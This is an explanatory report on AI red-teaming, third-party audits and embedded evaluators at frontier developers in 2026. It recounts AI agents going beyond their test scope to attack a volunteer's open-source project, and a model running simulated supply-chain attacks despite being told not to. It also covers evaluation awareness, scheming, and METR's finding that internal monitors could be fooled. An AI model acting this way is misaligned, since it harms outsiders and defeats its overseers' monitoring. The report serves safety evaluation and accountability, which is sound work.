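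The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. No one was watching the evaluation live, and AISI discovered the activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. It had published its findings on cheating four days before the activity began, so it already knew that models sometimes went out of scope. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

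AISI published its account in August, with a technical report that is 35 pages long, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute disclosed the models, the number of runs, the dates, the kinds of action and its own mistakes. Its public post did not name the open-source project or the people the agents had targeted. Before publishing, the institute informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with.

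Leaving out the names was reasonable, since readers can learn from the incident without them and the maintainer never agreed to take part, but it makes the account harder for outsiders to check. AISI said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products, according to Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because it sells no models and the report embarrassed the institute.

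Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These percentages are unreliable estimates of how often each model would take such actions, because the runs affected one another. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that it had left online.

The July test shows that a red team can harm people who don't know a test is taking place. A volunteer had to judge malicious code submitted by a government laboratory's agent, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A test plan therefore needs limits on what the agents can reach, someone who can stop a run in progress, and a designated person to warn outsiders if those limits fail. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and made changes along these lines. AISI's *Building a more secure environment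 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume.

AISI had studied similar behaviour in a simulation, where the agents could not reach anyone real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on September 28. A supply chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

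AISI then rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the agents to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The attacks under the rewritten instructions are stronger evidence of a problem than the 29.2%, because they are harder to blame on unclear scope.

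Help Net Security describes the kinds of attack activity without the detail needed to repeat it. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model may have detected signs that the environment was not real and behaved differently as a result. The simulation protected outsiders, but it left more doubt about what Astra would do on the live internet. AISI said only that it was "possible" the model would attempt the same thing there.

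OpenAI's own tests of Astra were more favourable. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct. A model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday coding and worse on a difficult hacking task, so a report giving only one result would mislead readers.

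### What a clean result supports

A successful attack proves that the attack is possible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this as a lower bound: a system that has completed a task can do at least that much. A test with no successes doesn't prove that an attack is impossible, because the testers may have missed an approach that works.

Testers can calculate how much a clean result rules out if their attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose they make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

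An attacker with a 1% success rate will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts, because the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but the test result is consistent with all of these rates. The table shows how many attempts must all fail to support a stronger claim.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 1,000 tries succeeds at that rate |
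|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

Long agent tests rarely come near these numbers. A model that failed all of 12 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 22%. Astra succeeded in all of its 12 runs, but its true success rate could be as low as 78%, though even one success is concerning when the capability is dangerous.

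Human attempts do not meet the assumptions behind this calculation. They are not independent, because a tester who fails usually tries a variation on the same idea, and testers on a team share ideas. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten variations on each of 30 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together. The test then covers only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%. Testers also learn during the test, so a tester's last attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

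Red-team testers also don't represent real attackers. They work for a few days, under rules, on threats that someone else chose. An attacker may spend months on one goal and will use the most promising method every time, whereas a good test spreads its effort over many methods. Once someone finds a jailbreak that works reliably, others can copy it, and the testers' average success rate no longer indicates how often attacks will succeed.

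A clean report can therefore support a claim such as "20 testers with these skills spent 400 hours on this version, with these safeguards on, and did not find a way through", but not the claim that the safeguard is secure. The report should use the 1% figure, if at all, only for automated attempts where nothing carries over from one attempt to the next.

### Whether red-teaming is a show of safety

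Critics say that companies use red-teaming to look safe without becoming safer. The term comes from military war games in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming was meant to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it. AI companies mostly red-team finished models, when it is harder to address whether they should have built the product or what will happen when it is connected to other systems.

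They also object that a company can run a test and then do nothing about the results. They call the exercise "performative" unless the company tracks each finding, fixes the serious ones and checks that the fixes work.

Fixing the scope in advance and reporting every result partly addresses this charge. If a company announces that it will test one threat with 300 attempts, it cannot easily present the result as proof of general safety, or run five rounds and publish only the best. Readers can also see what the test left out, for example if it covered only English or tested the model without the tools that customers will connect to it.

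These rules do not ensure that the scope was right. The July incident supports Majumdar and colleagues on this point, because the danger came from a combination of the model, the open internet, a faulty task and the lack of live monitoring. A test of only the model's answers to written questions would have missed it.

Reporting can show whether a developer tried to fix a problem, though it cannot force a fix either. OpenAI says it retested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, the kind of follow-up Majumdar and colleagues want. Outsiders can judge such a claim only if the company publishes how many old jailbreaks it retried and how many still worked.

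## Setting up a third-party audit: scope, access and independence

An auditor with access to a company's records could check a claim like OpenAI's about retesting old jailbreaks. The auditor would ask which jailbreaks the company retried and on which version of the model, and then read the logs. An audit also examines the company's claims, internal workings and records, while a model test only provides evidence of how one version behaved under certain conditions.

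In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should look at the whole company, because a model that does well in tests can still cause harm if staff give it too much access or someone steals it. They list four kinds of risk to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and other organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

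### From a claim to a contract

An audit needs a claim that could turn out to be false. Suppose a developer says it would catch any AI agent that tried to do something harmful while working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, splits this kind of claim into three parts: the monitors cover the agent's activity, they detect harmful actions, and someone reviews the alert in time.

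A weakness in any part undermines the whole claim. As an invented example, if the monitors cover 90% of harmful activity and flag 80% of what they cover, and staff review half of those flags in time, the company stops only 36% of the harmful activity. An auditor who checked only how well the monitors recognise harm would report 80%.

OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But its monitors were not running on the cyber evaluations in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. High coverage of one kind of activity is weak evidence of coverage of another, so the auditor has to ask what the company left out of the calculation.

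The next choice is which systems to cover. Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so an audit limited to released products would miss what those models do in the meantime. Internal agents may also have fewer safeguards than the public versions, and may have access to the company's code or model weights.

Testing only the finished model also has the main limitation of AISI's Astra simulation, which is that a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, calls this evaluation awareness. A model that is also capable of deception could look harmless to the testers and act differently afterwards. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

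Apollo Research also wants outsiders to review how a model developed during training. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, takes different skills from building a model, and that one evaluator could apply those skills at several companies. The evaluator could examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. This would protect the developer's secrets, but readers would have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer.

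The auditor needs enough access to find things the company did not think to mention. That can mean using the live monitoring system, interviewing the staff who run it and reading incident reports. Brundage and colleagues also list records of how the company allocates computing power and makes safety decisions. It may be easier to give outsiders a copy of the monitoring system, but the auditor cannot easily tell whether the copy matches the live system.

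Developers worry that auditors will take valuable knowledge to a competitor. Having auditors work on site can reduce this risk, because the company can supply the computers, log what the auditor opens and check what leaves the building. A waiting period before an auditor can join a competitor also helps. The US already imposes a one-year ban on some senior bank examiners taking paid work with a bank they have examined.

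On-site auditors will still learn things by accident. According to GovAI's paper, they may overhear conversations, and employees may tell them about concerns they have not raised with management. This is one of the better reasons to have auditors on site, though the company may see it as a risk to control. The contract should specify what auditors may do with such information, since it may fall outside the agreed scope.

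A longer audit lets the auditor check more of the claim. METR spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's monitoring. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned two days of on-site work at OpenAI and extended it to six. Even a long audit's findings go out of date when the company changes its models or monitors. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

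Someone also has to pay for the audit. In the OpenAI investigation, the AI tools that helped read the agents' transcripts and messages used roughly $400,000 of credits. If the company pays, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it the next contract. A pooled industry fund or a government could pay instead, but the company could still limit access for an auditor it disliked.

A company that chooses its own auditor can influence the audit by looking for one who asks easier questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to make this harder. An oversight body could also choose the auditor instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, can request an external review of its risk reports. The blogger Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

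Before work begins, the company and the auditor should also agree on what happens if the auditor finds imminent danger, such as an agent attacking another company. A confidentiality agreement written for ordinary findings could leave the auditor unsure whether to warn anyone outside the company. GovAI's paper describes four options: having no formal procedure, or escalating to a senior safety employee, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government body.

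Contacting these people one at a time may be too slow in an emergency. When AISI's agents went out of scope in July, it took three days to notice and less than an hour to end the runs. The contract should therefore name someone who can stop the activity immediately, set a deadline in hours, and state when the auditor may contact the authorities or the intended victim directly. An auditor could raise a false alarm, but stopping a run for an afternoon usually does little harm compared with an attack on a stranger's network.

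### Four levels of assurance

Two honest audits can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell how much an auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain | Whether it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Whether that information is complete, and what risks exist elsewhere in the company | Yes: the best of current practice |
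| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, using more non-public information and relying less on its statements | Whether the company has hidden something important | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Risks across the full range of systems and internal processes, with fewer assumptions | Whether the company has hidden something important, though with less room for doubt | Not yet |
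| AAL-4 | The same, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Whether the findings still hold after the company changes its systems | Not yet |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a starting point for all frontier developers. At this level, even a good audit today depends heavily on what the company chooses to tell the auditor. The two highest levels need technical methods that do not exist yet, so a company that says an audit has ruled out deception is claiming more than any auditor can currently establish.

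### GovAI's plan for evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to such arrangements in September 2026. GovAI's paper lists seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle, and recommends an answer to each.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What systems and practices could evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment (whether models behave as intended) |
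| How could they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work and a reason for any refusal |
| How long could the assessment last? | Continuously, with periodic reviews of flexible length only as a temporary substitute |
| When could it take place? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
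| What terms could govern it? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| How could the public learn the findings? | Through detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow rights to redact |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually a government body if those fail to act |

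The developer would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and later report on its progress. This follow-up matters because auditors usually cannot make a company fix the weaknesses they find.

METR's three weeks at Anthropic give the plan some support, because they showed that an outsider could do useful work on live systems. But one person examined only part of one of the three recommended areas at one company. Continuous coverage of all three areas at several companies would need many more people with the right skills, and the paper acknowledges that few organisations can do this work. In the near term, a developer may have to choose between broad coverage by less specialised staff and narrow coverage by experts.

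### Accenture and the test of independence

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask developers to bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, and let them be open about their methods and findings. They also ask that evaluators be protected from retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and loss of funding.

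Its conditions on independence are the most specific. AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them. Evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, or accept payment that depends on what they find.

On the same day, Anthropic said the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

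Accenture already had a large business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to sell Claude to other companies, and Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt a product that Accenture sells. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

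Accenture therefore appears to fail the condition on commercial business, even if its staff are honest. A harsh report could put its other business at risk, even though nothing in the announcement suggests that its payment depends on its findings. Working for several developers may not solve the problem. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture had announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI only days before the one with Anthropic.

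The best argument for choosing Accenture is that few organisations have the skill to do this work, and fewer have enough staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also describes the supply of outside assessors as relatively undeveloped. Anthropic says that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help the firm evaluate the models. That knowledge is more relevant to how Claude behaves in a bank or a hospital than to whether an unreleased model could evade monitoring inside Anthropic.

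The shortage is a good reason to use Accenture's staff for some of the work, but not to rely on its judgement alone. The partnership is not exclusive, and Anthropic planned to name more evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic has also said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

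METR was one candidate and was in talks to take part using its own money. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have also given it free access and tokens (credits for using their models). A nonprofit that depends on a company for access could lose that access if it offends the company, even if it accepts no payment.

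No available auditor is fully independent, so it is more useful to compare what kinds of dependence each has and how it handles them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until such a body exists, using two evaluators with different funders gives readers some protection, especially if each can say publicly where it disagrees with the other.

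### What laws and pledges require

Voluntary audits unfairly burden the developers that agree to them. Those developers may have to deal with embarrassing findings and with records that a court could order them to hand over, while competitors that refuse audits face neither. A legal duty to undergo audits would spread that burden across the industry.

The annual audits under Illinois' SB 315 will check whether developers comply with the section of the law on safety frameworks. These frameworks must include a description of how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The audits can establish whether a company has met its legal duties, but they may not establish whether its models are safe. And because the developer hires the auditor, the law does little to solve the problem of companies choosing who audits them.

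Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. This is closer to a model test than to an audit of the company, though it gives evidence that a check of paperwork would miss.

The only federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by choosing a weak auditor, though it might suffer some embarrassment.

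### What METR found inside four companies

Much of the public evidence on how in-depth audits work comes from METR. In its broadest exercise, METR examined the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and published the results in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models.

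METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without humans knowing. This was a judgement about what could happen and did not mean that METR had found such a deployment.

The three weeks at Anthropic were part of this exercise. METR's David Rein tried to get past the company's monitoring. He found that some internal activity went unmonitored, that agents had broad permissions, and that the monitors were easy to fool. One flaw could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making a monitor much less likely to see it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that an outside test would have missed it.

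According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the models were so bad at key parts of the process that they could not yet cause meaningful damage. But a company cannot rely on that for long, since its next model may be better at them. The assessment covered only the four weeks to March 16, and METR's account of the work at Anthropic does not mention checking whether staff reviewed alerts properly.

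### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk, examining the company's case instead of building its own. For the first of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR could compare the redacted and unredacted drafts to see what would be withheld from the public.

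In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work or otherwise act against their intentions. METR again saw an unredacted version, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it considered several steps in the argument weak. It disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, which might have made Anthropic's alignment tests less sensitive. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

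METR (2026) published a second, more critical review in May. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model, and METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

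METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Its own tests had found the model incapable of such research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. In the March review, too, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Neither review could have given the same assurance to someone deciding whether to release the model. Saying only that METR "agreed" with Anthropic would also leave out its judgement that the company had failed to prove its case.

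Reviewers have had very different levels of access, even when reviewing the same document. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the company's own account can find gaps in its reasoning, but are unlikely to discover facts the company left out.

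For another section of the August report, Anthropic gave METR extensive additional non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. An audit should be able to produce this kind of disagreement, since the threshold exists to give warning before the risk becomes high.

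METR also published a longer report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind that conclusion.

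## Who decides what an auditor may publish

Anthropic could remove METR's analysis of bottlenecks because METR had agreed to let it redact any non-public information. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic used this power and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under a different contract, readers might not have learned the conclusions or known that any evidence was missing.

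### How a contract can bury a finding

If an auditor working inside a developer finds that the monitors on the developer's AI agents were off for a month, several contract terms affect whether the public hears about it.

If the auditor needs the company's approval to publish, the company can suppress a finding by not replying. If the company has only a veto, it must object to block publication. A contract protects the auditor better if it gives the auditor the final say over its conclusions and lets the company remove only specified details.

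A confidentiality clause can effectively give a developer a veto over what an auditor publishes. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Almost everything an auditor learns inside a company is confidential, so the contract has to explicitly allow the auditor to publish findings about risks and company practices.

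The permitted grounds for redaction matter just as much. A right to remove "any non-public information" would let the company cut the dates, the number of agents and the failure itself, while a right to remove customer data would not let it cut any of these. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which Zvi quotes, lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction helps but is hard to enforce, because an embarrassing finding usually involves confidential systems too. If the agreement instead has a short list of permitted grounds, the auditor doesn't have to prove the company's motive.

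Even a justified redaction can mislead readers who don't know about it. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some details supporting its key claims were removed without a note. After METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the redactions in an online discussion and said that none had affected the conclusions. They included longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR's November report on Anthropic goes further, with a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

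A company can also delay a report until it no longer matters. If the company takes four months to review a draft, it may have replaced the model by then. METR sent companies a draft of the Frontier Risk Report one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek approval. The fixed date lets METR publish even if a company doesn't respond. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says OpenAI will receive Transluce's report in advance but gives no deadline for OpenAI's response.

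Companies could also withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report partway through, for any reason. In the invented example, the developer could end the audit as soon as the auditor asked for the monitoring logs. A contract can let the auditor announce the withdrawal and publish what it has already found, though it can't make a reluctant company cooperate.

Auditors may first hear of a problem from an employee, so they also need rules on using what staff tell them. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned the month without monitors, Apollo would have to find other evidence or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

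The attestation rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. However, it gives OpenAI a lot of control over facts that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's spoken instruction to ignore an alert. METR was able to publish less formal evidence from Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in interviews and informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR labelled the figure as self-reported, so readers can discount it.

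### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One of them said that by October 8 Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

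Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted the right to approve at least some evaluators' reports.

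METR proposed its own terms on October 14. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report on CNA. An employee is less likely to mention a monitoring failure in front of a manager, yet one measure discussed in the talks was to have company staff watch the embedded evaluators work.

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators:

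| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third, METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A trial period like this lets Anthropic see whether a new evaluator protects its secrets, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to keep its first report mild.

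### What OpenAI agreed with four evaluators

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements as the first phase of OpenAI's plan.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Duration or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
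| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run in the first phase; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks from early December, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

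Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail. The comparison below also includes METR's agreement with Anthropic. Some details come from TechCrunch, as relayed in two UA.News articles, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI with Apollo and Transluce |
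|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models and records; OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Approval or veto | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Both evaluators control their conclusions, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
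| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Confidential information (Apollo) or any non-public information (Transluce) |
| Right to discuss redactions | METR can explain them and dispute them publicly | Both can say how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo speaks to staff chosen by OpenAI, and needs attestation or independent evidence to publish what they say |

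METR's agreement with Anthropic protects an unfavourable finding better than Transluce's with OpenAI or SecureBio's with Anthropic, mainly because it gives the company fewer grounds for removing the evidence. Transluce has more freedom to publish than SecureBio, whose reports need Anthropic's approval.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its developers, it couldn't tell the public, even though OpenAI's staff might already be using the model. The finding would still reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Both arrangements make it harder for managers to hide a problem from the committee, but the public would have to rely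 on the committee to act.

Transluce also plans to publish what access it requested and which of those requests OpenAI declined. Readers could then see gaps that a list of redactions would not show, because a company can redact only what the evaluator has already found.

### What companies have redacted so far

OpenAI's earlier work with METR and Redwood Research shows that evaluators may hold back even when the company has no veto. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings.

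But METR and Redwood also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced their decisions on drafting, editing and redacting. A ban on vetoes would not solve that problem, but a legal duty to admit investigators would reduce the pressure.

In October, OpenAI said it had also run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company and examined its safeguards. METR said OpenAI again made redactions that limited which findings it could publish, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

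METR's November findings on Anthropic are better evidence that an auditor can publish something a company may not welcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, after studying the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, said the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" how much AI development was speeding up. The redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, but it could still criticise the report.

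This work began before the October 15 agreement and was separate from it, so it doesn't test the agreement's narrower redaction clause. If the categories reported by UA.News are complete, Anthropic would have less power to remove evidence under the new terms. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should show how broadly Anthropic interprets those terms.

### When a trade secret is also safety evidence

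A model's architecture, or internal design, is one of a developer's most valuable secrets. Anthropic considers the risk of a leak high, so it tells employees not to share its models' architecture with METR. OpenAI has similar concerns. On September 1, The Information published a story about a technique OpenAI had allegedly used in Astra. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, who deny leaking confidential information.

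Evaluators can be a source of leaks too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information. When it was starting out, Apollo Research (2023) acknowledged that leaking a developer's intellectual property could threaten Apollo's survival and cause serious harm if the information reached the wrong people.

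But the same secret can determine how risky a model is. Many current models write out their reasoning, which people can check for signs of misbehaviour. Some AI company employees have discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model works this way may overestimate how much its written reasoning reveals.

METR can challenge the redaction of something it has seen, but Anthropic's restriction on architecture also prevents it from evaluating the design in the first place. As a compromise, developers could disclose the effect that matters for safety, such as how much of a model's reasoning people can still read, without disclosing the design behind it. Apollo's work at OpenAI could provide some of this evidence, since one of the four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether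 reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable.

Anthropic also gives a safety reason for secrecy. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what was speeding up its research could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says*, 2026). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and that the information was commercially sensitive.

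The argument is plausible, since a working method for faster AI research would be useful to every competitor. It also supports what Anthropic would want for commercial reasons. That makes METR's right under the October agreement to dispute redactions especially valuable, because METR will have seen the evidence and can say if it thinks Anthropic removed too much.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

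On September 12, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. The November agreements don't meet that standard. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment of the training run is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, it accepted "scoped rules of access" for a pilot at OpenAI. Apollo presumably thought limited access was better than none, but the pilot is inadequate by its earlier standard.

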